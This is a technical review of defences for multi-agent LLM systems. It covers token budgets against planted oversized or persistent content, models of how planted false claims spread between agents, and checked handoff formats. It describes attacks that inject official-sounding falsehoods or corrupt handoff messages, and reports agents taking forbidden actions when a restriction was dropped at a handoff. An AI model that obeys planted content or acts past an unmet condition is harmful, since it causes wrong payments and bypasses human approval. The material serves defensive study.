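**A one-time budget.** Each subtask receives tokens once:

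$$B = \left\lceil (1+\epsilon)\,\max(\hat{Y},\,q_1) \right\rceil$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the expected need based on harmless training runs, $q_1$ is the maximum the first request could use, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin, set at 2%. To estimate $\hat{Y}$, the developers take the need of the most demanding subtask in each training job and choose a value near the top of the resulting range. With the paper's settings, the calibration formula requires at least 19 training jobs. Restarting the agent, renaming it or making a new plan does not renew the budget.

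**Reservation before each call.** The Gateway counts the input tokens, adds the most tokens it will allow for the answer and reserves the total. After the call, it charges the account for the tokens actually used and returns the rest. If the account can't cover the reservation, the call doesn't go ahead.

Suppose the reader's subtask is expected to need 80,000 tokens, which gives it a budget of 81,600. Its first call has 20,000 input tokens and may write up to 16,000, so the Gateway reserves 36,000. The reader writes only 2,000, so the call uses 22,000 and leaves 59,600. Then the price portal returns a planted text of 32,000 tokens. The next call would have 54,000 input tokens and require a reservation of 70,000, so the Gateway refuses it before the model reads any of the planted text. With an ordinary reply of 3,000 tokens, the reservation would be 41,000 and the call would go through.

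A single ledger covers the whole job:

$$H = S + P + A_{\text{subtasks}} + A_{\text{free}} + A_{\text{recovery}}$$

$H$ is the overall token cap, $S$ is the number of tokens used, and $P$ is the number reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are the unused tokens in subtask accounts, in the general pool and in the recovery pool. As long as no call uses more than its reservation, total token use can't exceed $H$.

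When a subtask runs out of tokens, repeats itself without progress or encounters a temporary fault, the Host stops it and may try to recover. Recovery draws on a separate pool that nobody can refill (10% of the overall cap in the experiments), with at most three attempts for the entire job. The Host restarts the agent with a new context built from confirmed facts, leaving out content it has isolated. Before doing so, it checks whether any interrupted action went through, and it repeats the action only if it can confirm that it didn't. In the contract chain, this would prevent recovery from paying a supplier twice.

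### What the defence saved and what it cost

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on customer service, banking and similar tasks, using 127 test tasks and two models. The comparison agent had the same task graph but none of the other protections, so the results don't measure the effect of the graph itself. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the average results without an attack and under the heaviest version of each attack were:

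| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% for both |
| One tool output with 512 KiB of planted text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Up to four persistent texts of 128 KiB | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% undefended, 43% defended |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% undefended, 48% defended |

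The defence worked best against oversized output. Across all four sizes tested, from 64 to 512 KiB, the defended agent used between 201,400 and 219,300 tokens per task. With the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the defence reduced average use at the largest size from about 720,000 tokens to 186,000. Against false timeouts, it reduced Qwen's token use by only 5.1%, because the planted errors were very short and each added little to the history.

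The defence did less well against persistent content, where the agent used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed a quarter fewer tasks than without it. Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the defence, slightly more than the 482,000 without it. When the attacker planted one, two or three texts, success rates were similar or slightly better with the defence. The drop with four texts may be due to the limit of three recovery attempts, because a fourth text could interrupt an agent that had none left. The experiments don't test this, but raising the limit to four would.

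The attack was also fairly mild. The undefended agent used only 95,000 extra tokens on average, fewer than it would need to read all four texts once, assuming four characters per token. In a longer job, the agent could re-read the texts in more calls, so the defence might save much more.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on the cost of a failed task. At $10 per million tokens, it saves about $62 per hundred tasks under the persistent attack, but 14 fewer tasks are completed, so it pays for itself only if redoing a failed task costs less than about $4.40. Under the 512 KiB attack, it saves about $700 and three fewer tasks are completed, which puts the break-even cost at more than $230. Cheaper models would lower both break-even costs. A company that can't predict the size of an attack may also want a firm limit on its losses, even if ordinary attacks cost less than the failed tasks.

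Recovery raised the defended agent's task completion rate from 21% to 58% under persistent content, from 23% to 64% under oversized output and from 31% to 55% under false errors, averaged over all attack strengths. A hard budget alone would have limited the company's spending but left most tasks unfinished, which would satisfy an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

### What the defence has to trust

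The spending guarantee holds only if the Host and Gateway are secure and agents have no other route to a model. An agent that can read a provider's access key from a configuration file could make calls that never appear in the ledger. The provider must also count tokens accurately and enforce the limit on each answer.

Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit, which would let a call's charge exceed its reservation. But OpenAI's Responses API counts reasoning towards its limit, as the blank GPT-5.2 Codex answers showed, so the risk depends on the service. A builder can test a service by setting a low limit on a difficult question and comparing the bill with the reservation.

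Reservations also tie up money. Khan's simplest estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tool brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds per call.

The completion tests need a trusted record to check against. They can confirm a payment from a bank's records, but no database can confirm that the reader interpreted an ambiguous notice clause correctly. The fixed graph suits jobs whose steps are known in advance, but an agent researching an unfamiliar legal question may discover halfway through that it needs a step nobody planned.

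An attacker can still waste whatever the budget allows. The expected need is based on the most demanding subtasks, so an easy subtask gets a larger budget than it needs. *Beyond Max Tokens* showed that attackers can tailor an attack to such a budget, whereas Chen and colleagues tested attacks that did not adjust to the defence. A false claim in a contract adds hardly any tokens, so a token budget won't stop it.

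### Budgets for the contract chain

The company could give each supplier a single budget shared by all four agents, so that retries by the analyst and the reader count against the same limit. At 80,000 tokens for each of the sixty suppliers, the ordinary budgets would total 4.8 million tokens. If that is 90% of the overall cap, the recovery pool would hold the remaining 533,000 or so. A hostile supplier could exhaust its own budget without reducing those of the other 59.

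The recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy* needs more protection because all subtasks share its three attempts. A single bad contract could use all of them and leave none for a supplier whose portal really did time out. Allowing one attempt per supplier, with a fixed share of the pool, would prevent this.

A supplier whose token budget runs out should stay in the table with a status such as "not processed, token limit reached". The analyst can then leave it out of the comparison, and the payment agent can hold its payment until a person has looked at the contract.

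## Estimating how far one agent's error will spread

The analyst agent can leave out a supplier marked "not processed", but it gets no warning if the reader agent reports a 90-day notice period for a contract that sets 30 days. The wrong figure enters the comparison, then the recommendation, and may lead to an unwanted renewal. Engineers call it a cascade when an error spreads to the agents that rely on it.

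Researchers have used formulas to predict how far errors spread between agents and experiments to measure it, and the results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, nearly every agent ended up repeating a single planted error. In another, the answers at the end of a chain of agents contained fewer unsupported claims than those at the start.

### A model borrowed from epidemics

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats a false claim like an infection. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output states or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

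Their spread model represents the agents as a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ reads $j$'s output. A table called $A$ records the arrows, with a 1 for each pair that has one and a 0 for each pair that doesn't. The remaining symbols are:

- $s_i(t)$, the probability that agent $i$ holds the false claim after round $t$
- $\mathcal{N}(i)$, the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads
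- $\beta$ (transmission), the probability that one agent's wrong output makes a reader of it adopt the claim in the next round
- $\delta$ (recovery), the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for any reason

The probability for the next round is then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\left[1-\prod_{j\in\mathcal{N}(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\right]$$

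The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and did not recover, and the second covers an agent that newly picks it up. Inside the square brackets, $\beta s_j(t)$ is the chance that agent $j$ holds the claim and passes it on. Multiplying the chances that each neighbour fails to pass it on gives the chance that none does, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

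The formula assumes that each neighbour's influence is independent and that $\beta$ is the same for every arrow. Both assumptions are rough. If two agents run on the same language model and repeat the same mistake, the second adds little risk, because a reader that rejects the mistake from one will probably reject it from the other.

### Two rounds with six agents

To estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout. When every agent could read all the others, the best fit was $\beta = 0.37$ and $\delta = 0.025$.

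Suppose six agents all read each other's outputs and one of them starts with a wrong figure. In the first round, each of the other five reads one wrong output, so it has a 0.37 chance of adopting the figure. The first agent has a 0.975 chance of keeping it.

In the second round, each of the five can pick up the error from the first agent or from any of the other four. The chance that none of them passes it on is

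$$(1-0.37\times0.975)\,(1-0.37\times0.37)^4 \approx 0.355$$

An agent that doesn't yet hold the error therefore adopts it with probability 0.645, which gives

$$0.975\times0.37 + 0.63\times0.645 \approx 0.77$$

The expected number of agents holding the error rises from 1 to 2.8 after one round and 4.8 after two. After a third round, each of the other five agents would hold it with probability 0.94.

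These numbers are only as reliable as the fit behind them. A random codeword has no meaning, so agents have no reason to reject it, and 0.37 measures how often they repeat text rather than accept a wrong price. The fitted $\beta$ also depends heavily on layout. It was 0.67 for a star, in which one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and 0.92 for a one-way chain. If $\beta$ described only how readily an agent adopts what it reads, it should have been about the same in both. A builder therefore can't reuse a value fitted to one layout in another.

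### The condition for early growth

While few agents hold the claim, the update equation is close to a simple multiplication:

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}(t)$ lists the probabilities for all agents, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which carries each agent's own value forward. The long-run growth depends on $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of $A$. This is the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the arrows multiply a signal that keeps circulating. The error grows at first if $(1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$ is greater than 1, or more simply if

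$$\beta\rho(A) > \delta$$

In a fully connected group, $\rho(A)$ is the number of agents minus one. For the six agents, $\beta\rho(A)$ is $0.37\times5=1.85$, far above 0.025. The growth factor is $0.975+1.85=2.825$, which matches the rise from 1 to 2.8 in the first round.

With recovery this low, almost any loop meets the condition. Two agents that read each other have a spectral radius of only 1, but $\beta$ is about 15 times $\delta$. The condition is therefore little help in judging which of two designs is safer. Xie and colleagues report it for two frameworks, each with no defence and with a message filter at two strengths. All six settings met the condition, yet the final share of agents holding the error ranged from 4% to 80%. They rightly describe their risk ratio, $\beta\rho(A)/\delta$, as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor.

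### Why the condition fails for a one-way chain

The contract chain runs in one direction without loops, so $\rho(A)$ is zero. The condition becomes $0>\delta$, which is false for any $\beta$. Taken literally, this means an error can't grow in this chain even if every agent copies everything it receives.

An error can still reach the end. If each agent runs once, a wrong figure has a $\beta^3$ chance of surviving all three handoffs. With the fitted value for a chain, $\beta = 0.92$, that is $0.92^3$, or about 78%.

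The condition describes what happens in the long run, which resolves the contradiction. In the spread model, the first agent eventually drops the error and nobody passes it back, so the error dies out. But with the chain's fitted recovery of 0.005, the first agent would have a 50% chance of still holding the error after about 138 rounds. The experiment lasted five rounds, and the payment agent may need only one round to send the money.

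Xie and colleagues fit their model to a one-way chain of five agents, in which 92% of agents ended up repeating the codeword, although their condition rules out growth in a chain. They never discuss this problem, and their table of threshold results leaves chains out. The update equation still works for a chain, and only the shortcut condition fails. However, the good fit is limited evidence for the equation, because they gave every agent the same starting probability and compared only the group average at four later points. This does not test whether the equation correctly predicts how an error moves from one agent to the next.

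Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use a method that suits one-way chains better. They run each task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a judging model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimate how strongly each agent responds, then add up the effects along every path to the final answer:

$$\hat{y} = C\left(\sum_{k=0}^{L} W^k\right) M B\, z$$

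The planted change is $z$, and $B$ describes which agents' inputs it enters. $M$ describes how each agent turns a changed input into a changed output, and $W$ describes how those changes pass from one agent to the next. $L$ is the number of handoffs on the longest path, and $C$ picks out the final answer. Because the sum stops at $L$, the result does not depend on what would happen after infinitely many rounds.

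Suppose a change of size 1 in the reader's table changes the analyst's output by 0.8. The writer passes on half of that change, and the payment agent passes on 0.9 of what the writer sends it, so this path contributes $0.8\times0.5\times0.9=0.36$. If the payment agent also reads the analyst's output directly and passes on 0.3 of the change, this second path adds $0.8\times0.3=0.24$, for a total of 0.60.

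Yu and colleagues tested six layouts with three Qwen models. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The method is therefore good at ranking designs by sensitivity. It predicts how much the content of an answer will change, not the chance that a payment will be wrong.

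### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted an error in six widely used agent frameworks, with three or four agents in each. The error was a plausible but outdated notice in one agent's standing instructions. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% of agents had adopted it in the sixth, LangChain.

Layout affected how fast the error spread much more than the final result. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached all the workers once the central agent had adopted it, and in groups with a shared conversation, it reached everyone within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error. The two chain frameworks, LangChain and MetaGPT, passed work only forwards, so the growth condition would have predicted no growth in either.

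These rates are high partly because the error was in a notice in the agents' standing instructions. Language models learn to follow such instructions, and the agents had little reason to doubt the notice. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, in plain words. It rarely reached the final result, except in MetaGPT on maths problems, where it did in 47% of runs. When they reworded the claim to sound official, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

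How an error is presented can therefore matter more than the layout. A notice period that the reader has guessed does not sound official, but it appears in the usual column of the table, so the analyst has no reason to object.

**Hub agents.** In two star-shaped frameworks, the researchers compared an error that began with the central agent with one that began with a worker:

| Framework | Error starts at the central agent | Error starts at a worker |
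|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% of agents adopt it | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% of agents adopt it | 9.7% |

The gap is six- to tenfold, but in the early-growth formula an error at the centre of a four-agent star has only about 1.7 times the effect of one at a worker. One likely reason is that the formula uses the same $\beta$ in both directions, whereas workers seem to accept a supervisor's instructions much more readily than a supervisor accepts their results. If the company added a coordinator that summarised all messages for the other agents, it would need to check the coordinator's output first.

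**Late corrections.** Xie and colleagues corrected an error at different points in MetaGPT's workflow. An average of 1.0 rounds contained the error when it was corrected at step 2, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This measure includes wrong material that built up before the correction, so it rises with delay even if late corrections don't fail more often. It therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a group becomes harder to correct over time, but it does suggest that later corrections leave more work to redo. If an error is found in the reader's table, only one record needs fixing. If it is found after the writer has finished, the comparison and the recommendation must also be redone.

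### A chain in which the hallucination score fell

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) let errors arise naturally in chains of two or three agents. The agents answered questions on general topics such as photosynthesis, DNA and the Roman Empire, and each received the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers scored answers for hallucination from 0 to 1 by splitting them into claims and assessing the claims with reference facts and a judging model.

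The study covers 500 runs, half of them with three agents. In the three-agent runs, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both scores fell less in the two-agent chains, hallucination from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

The two measures can fall together because an agent can make an answer safer by removing things from it. Jamshidi and colleagues traced what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

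| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed false or unsupported | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It had been true and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
| It changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were common, but so were deletions. Deleting a doubtful sentence may improve an encyclopedia-style answer. But if the analyst in the contract chain left out a real cap on price rises, its hallucination score would improve and the recommendation would get worse.

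The order of the models accounts for part of the fall. Each model's average matches the average for one position, so in the main runs GPT-5.3 must always have written the first answer, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B the third. LLaMA may simply have made fewer unsupported claims. A further test ran the three models in all six orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.417 for a single agent, so reading earlier answers seems to help. On a rough comparison, about half of the original fall came from the chain and the rest from the choice of final model.

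The chain also scored lower on accuracy than both a single agent (0.792) and a single agent that could look up documents (0.815). A builder who cares mainly about correct facts would gain more from adding document lookup than from adding two more agents.

The paper planned to test chains of five and seven agents and chains with planted errors, but reports no results for them, so it doesn't show whether the score would keep falling in a longer chain.

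### Groups with and without a planted error

Errors do grow in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also by Jamshidi. Six agents discussed 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. With no attack, the hallucination rate stayed at 0.6%. It rose from 8.2% to 14.6% when one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round, and from 8.9% to 16.4% when the attack corrupted the verifier that checked the claims.

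The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another table gives a rate of 1.8% for the undisturbed group. The paper also reports that hallucination grew by a factor of 1.28 after the planted claims, while the round-by-round rates imply 1.78.

Under attack, the agents hallucinated more when they communicated more. Hallucination grew by 18% when the agents formed a ring, by 37% when all of them were connected, and by 45% when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. The hallucination rate rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve, and from 8.2% with one round to 16.1% with ten.

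This paper also estimates a reproduction number, which is how many further adoptions one false claim causes. If the number is below 1, the claim should fade. In the ring it was 0.86, yet hallucination still grew, perhaps because agents add new errors in every round. This is a second case in which relying on a single threshold would make a builder too confident.

A group's hallucination rate can rise during a discussion and still end up lower than a single agent's. The undefended group's rate rose by about a third from the first round, but it finished at 11.8%, compared with 13.1% for a single agent.

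### Faulty agents and incomplete messages

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The study made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and measured the damage to the finished work. The average task score, out of 100, fell by 23.7 points in one-way systems, 10.5 in flat systems (where agents talk back and forth) and 5.5 in hierarchical systems.

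The hierarchical systems probably did best because an agent at the top received several versions of the same answer and could compare them. A hierarchy whose workers each do a different job would lack this advantage. There were only two systems for each layout, so other differences between the systems could also explain part of the gap.

The task mattered about as much as the layout. Scores fell by 22.6 points for writing code but only 4.7 for translation, where one wrong sentence does little harm to the rest. A contract table is more like code because one wrong number can change the result.

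Obvious errors sometimes did less damage than subtle ones. When the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three systems performed better because other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. In one example, an agent spotted a planted mistake and asked for a repair that also fixed an older, genuine one. In all six systems, a comment stating that a bug had been fixed could lead agents to accept code that still contained it.

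Systems rank differently when messages are incomplete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) intercepted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs and delayed, altered, shortened or removed them. Flat systems still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

The hierarchy did badly here because the fault removed evidence that the top agent couldn't get any other way. Flat systems gained nearly all their advantage at the last handoff, where results and supporting evidence go to the agent that checks them or makes the decision. When that message was lost in administrative tasks, flat systems still succeeded at least 94% of the time, and the other two layouts always failed. Switching to a flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed cases, while switching to another language model rescued at most 4.5%.

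Among these failures, 20.7% of those with complete records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate warning. The figure rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. The shortened message was still valid, so the next agent carried on.

### Why the results disagree

The studies start from different errors and count different things:

| Study | Starting error | What it counts | What a builder can predict from it |
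|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A planted codeword or false claim | Agents that adopt it | How quickly a trusted error spreads in each layout |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Unsupported claims and accuracy in each answer | What repeated revision does to general-knowledge text |
| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | The models' own mistakes, with or without planted claims | False claims in each round | Whether extra rounds or agents add risk |
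| Huang and colleagues | One faulty agent | Score for the finished task | Which tasks and layouts lose most |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, altered or shortened messages | Tasks completed and silent failures | Whether a second route to the evidence would help |

Researchers disagree about whether chains amplify or reduce errors partly because they use different measures. Suppose the reader agent makes ten claims, one of them false, and the analyst repeats it as the only false claim in a report of twenty. Xie and colleagues would record amplification because the number of agents holding the error has doubled from one to two, while Jamshidi and colleagues would record a reduction because the share of false claims has halved from 10% to 5%.

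The rest of the disagreement depends largely on whether later agents have independent information. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a false statement about photosynthesis, but training won't have taught it the notice period in a private contract. The hierarchical systems in the faulty-agent study could compare several answers, and the flat systems in the message study could get the evidence another way. The outdated notice in *From Spark to Fire*, which was hard to refute, spread almost everywhere.

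The contract chain is one of the cases in which errors persist, because the later agents receive neither the contracts nor a second version of the figures. The analyst might catch an implausible notice period, such as 900 days, but it has no basis for rejecting an incorrect figure of 90 days.

### Errors that begin with an overflow

None of these studies starts from a real context overflow. Xie and colleagues list limited context windows as one source of spontaneous errors but don't test it. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues come closest, because a message with missing fields looks much like a truncated answer. But they deliberately removed the fields with software, and a real overflow can damage an answer in other ways.

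*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs in which the errors were not planted. The median distance between the original error and its first visible symptom was five recorded steps. In one set of runs, invented facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5. Of the 95 runs, 23 ended with no answer because the agents stalled, ran out of budget or had their output truncated. That count includes truncation only as a way for a run to end, so it doesn't show how many errors began with truncation. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents stop an error in time.

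The contract chain has only three handoffs, so an error that takes five steps to become visible would show up only after the payment agent had acted.

### An estimate for the contract chain

A builder can get a better estimate of the transmission rate by testing the actual agents than by borrowing a rate from a paper. For each handoff, the builder puts a plausible wrong number into 50 test tables and counts how often the next agent relies on it. If the analyst relies on the wrong number in 46 of the 50 tables, its transmission rate is 0.92, with a margin of error of about 0.08.

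If all three handoffs have this rate and the reader invents five notice periods in a batch of sixty contracts, about four of the invented periods would reach the payment agent, since $5\times0.92^3\approx3.9$. Lowering the rate at one handoff to 0.5 would reduce that to about two.

Multiplying the rates can seriously underestimate the risk because some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose half of all wrong figures are implausible and every agent rejects them, while the other half look normal and every agent accepts them. Tested separately, each handoff would let through 50% of the errors, so multiplying the rates for three handoffs would predict that 12.5% reach the end. In the real chain, the analyst would remove all the implausible figures and the rest would pass every handoff, so 50% would reach the end. The builder should therefore also plant errors in the reader's output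 and count how many affect the payment agent's final decision.

A supplier missing from a truncated table needs no such calculation. Without a separate list of suppliers, the omission will pass every handoff.

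## Checking what one agent passes to the next

If the harness has its own list of suppliers, it can detect at the first handoff that the reader agent has omitted one, provided the agent's message is in a format that software can compare with the list. Ordinary code can count records and look up quotations in the contracts, but it can do little with a prose summary.

### A message that code can check

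The message should keep facts recorded by the harness apart from text written by the model. In an example for coding agents that take over interrupted work, *Handoff Debt* (2026) puts the changed files and the latest test result in one part, and the previous agent's notes and advice in another.

In the contract chain, the harness can fill in the completion status, the counts and the stop reason. The reader fills in the contract terms. The message below is from the call with eight contracts, which fits in the context window. It shows one of the eight records.

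```json
{
  "from_harness": {
    "status": "complete",
    "stop_reason": "end_turn",
    "input_tokens_counted": 176000,
    "input_tokens_reported": 176000,
    "suppliers_expected": 8,
    "records_received": 8,
    "missing": []
  },
  "from_reader": [
    {
      "supplier": "S-031",
      "notice_days": 30,
      "quote": "Either party may end this agreement on thirty days' notice.",
      "source": "contracts/S-031, page 31"
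    }
  ]
}
```

The expected number comes from the company's supplier register, not from the reader. The two token counts match, so the service did not drop part of the input. The receiving code accepts the message and starts the analyst agent.

The original call with nine contracts filled the window after five records:

```json
{
  "from_harness": {
    "status": "partial",
    "stop_reason": "model_context_window_exceeded",
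    "input_tokens_counted": 192000,
    "input_tokens_reported": 192000,
    "suppliers_expected": 9,
    "records_received": 5,
    "missing": ["S-036", "S-037", "S-038", "S-039"]
  },
  "from_reader": [
    {
      "supplier": "S-035",
      "notice_days": 60,
      "quote": "The notice period is sixty days.",
      "source": "contracts/S-035, page 12"
    }
  ]
}
```

The last record looks normal, and only the harness's part reveals the problem. The receiving code keeps the five finished records, holds back the comparison and requests the four missing suppliers in a new call. Repeating the original call would fill the context window again, but a call with four contracts needs only about 128,000 tokens, including the space reserved for the answer.

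Each record links to a stored page instead of including its text, and the analyst can open the page if a figure looks odd. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a system that uses links in a similar way and makes the original evidence available again when something fails or the model withdraws an earlier conclusion. Because links only lead to evidence that was cited, the system also searches its archive for records that share terms or file paths with the current work. In the contract chain, such a search might find an amendment that the reader overlooked.

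A record could also include a label showing how well the evidence supports it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) points out that the recipient of a free-form summary can't tell which statements system records confirm, which rest on someone's memory, and which the two sources disagree on. For a price, the label might be "contract and invoice agree", "contract only" or "disputed".

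### Restrictions need a stop label

A handoff may also need to pass on a reason not to act. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with an unresolved condition, such as missing approval to send a document outside the company. They used only cases where a reviewing agent had correctly identified the condition, then varied the handoff. When the handoff left the condition for someone else to deal with, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of cases.

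The researchers also replayed 64 handoffs with two executing agents, which chose forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the handoff included a stop label, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. Removing only the stop label raised the rate to 7.0%, while removing any one of the other three left it at zero. In a separate test, the stop label alone cut the rate from 81.2% to zero, but the unmet condition alone cut it only to 73.4%.

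Part of this effect comes from the experiment's design, because the executing agents were instructed to treat explicit blockers as binding and caveats as optional, but a builder can give agents the same instructions. Instead of "bank details recently updated", the reader's message could be "STOP payment to S-034 until the finance team confirms the new account. Keep the invoice open." The pinned rule sets out what the payment agent should do in general, and this label identifies the supplier it applies to.

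### What code can check and what needs a model

| Check | Done by | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format (the schema) | Code | A missing field, or text where a number belongs | An invented number |
| Counts and supplier codes | Code | A missing or duplicate supplier | Two suppliers with swapped terms |
| Totals | Code | Prices that don't add up to the invoice total | Errors that cancel out |
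| Size | Code | A huge planted text | A short false claim |
| Quotation appears in the source | Code | An invented quotation | A real quotation with the wrong meaning |
| Source supports the claim | Model | A misread clause | An amendment that the checker never received |

A message can match its schema and still contain an invented notice period, such as 90 days when the real one is 30. Requiring a quotation makes invention harder, because code can search for the exact words on the cited page. But this search won't show whether a later amendment replaced the clause.

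Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of handoff in *Signed but Not Safe*. One agent read a request with two binding requirements and passed them to other agents, which had to choose values for three settings. The handoff was free text, JSON, or a list that paired each requirement's exact words with a condition that code could test, such as a maximum for the sum of two settings. Code discarded any list item whose quotation did not appear in the request, then tested the final decision against the remaining conditions.

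With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attacker, the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement in 62.5% of runs with free text, 56.2% with JSON and 14.6% with the list. JSON, which adds structure without checks, helped very little. The list led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same as JSON, so it mainly turned bad decisions into refusals. That is useful when the system is making a payment, but less so when it is writing a draft.

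The benefit also depended on the model. Two others, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, already made few bad decisions with JSON (2.8% and 8.3%) and made somewhat more with the list (11.1% and 16.7%).

The researchers then had code and a language model check the same decisions. Of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the model 59.0%. The model also raised more false alarms on correct decisions. The code missed the rest because the first agent had extracted a requirement wrongly or left it out. When the researchers gave the code a complete and correct list of requirements, it flagged every decision that broke one.

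A digital signature on the list lets code detect later changes. When the researchers altered unsigned lists in transit, the system carried out a bad decision in 79.2% of runs, because code tested the decision against the altered condition. With signed lists, it never carried out a bad decision, but it refused nearly every task.

Signing doesn't help if the list is already wrong when it is signed. When one hostile line corrupted the list before signing, the rate of bad decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% with gemma-4-12b. In the contract chain, a signature could show that the reader's table reached the analyst unchanged, but not that the reader had understood the contracts.

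### A record of claims and their origins

Xie and colleagues, whose spread model treats a false claim like an infection, also built a defence against it. Their software sits between the agents and keeps a lineage graph, a record of each claim's source and its links to claims that support or contradict it. Suppose the reader writes that supplier S-031 requires 90 days' notice and limits price rises to 3%. The software handles the message in five steps:

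1. It splits the message into single claims, one about the notice period and one about the price cap.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them gets a green label, one that contradicts them gets a red label, and anything else gets a yellow label.
3. It decides which yellow claims to verify. Speed mode verifies none and passes them on with a warning. Balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as one that summarises for the others. Strict mode verifies them all.
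4. To verify a claim, it retrieves outside evidence and asks a language model to judge. The claim turns green or red, or stays yellow if the evidence doesn't settle it.
5. If any claim is red, it holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the rejected claims, the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes claims that are still red and passes on yellow ones with a high-risk warning.

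If the contract archive is the outside evidence, Strict mode would look up page 31, find 30 days and return the message. Speed mode would pass on the 90-day figure with a warning, unless a confirmed claim already contradicted it.

### The 89% figure, its cost and its errors

Xie and colleagues report that their defence kept the planted falsehood out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The 89% is the average for Speed mode across three agent frameworks, three kinds of task (data analysis, maths and general knowledge) and three wordings of the false claim, with 40 runs of each combination.

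A third of those runs used the plain wording, which rarely succeeded even without a defence. The average was about 86% for the two wordings that made the claim sound official or urgent. The worst result was 58.3%, for the LangGraph framework with a claim presented as company policy.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
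|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, which replaces whole unsafe messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

AGrail kept out most false claims but rarely left usable work. Returning individual claims instead gave the sender a chance to correct them. Strict mode gained five percentage points over Speed mode but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

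Detecting false claims without blocking them was almost useless. When the researchers removed the step that blocks and returns claims, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, although the software still used about 35,000 tokens per run on the task.

The software also makes mistakes. In a separate test, the small language model that assigns green labels gave one to 2.3% of claims that did not deserve it, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These percentages imply a test set of only about 52 claims, so they are rough. A larger version of the small model made no such errors and was also faster, so it is the better choice for builders with enough memory to run it.

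If the software wrongly gives the 90-day notice period a green label, it will approve every later repetition and reject the correct 30 days as a contradiction. It also can't flag a supplier that no agent mentions, because there is no claim to check, so the contract chain would still need the harness's counts.

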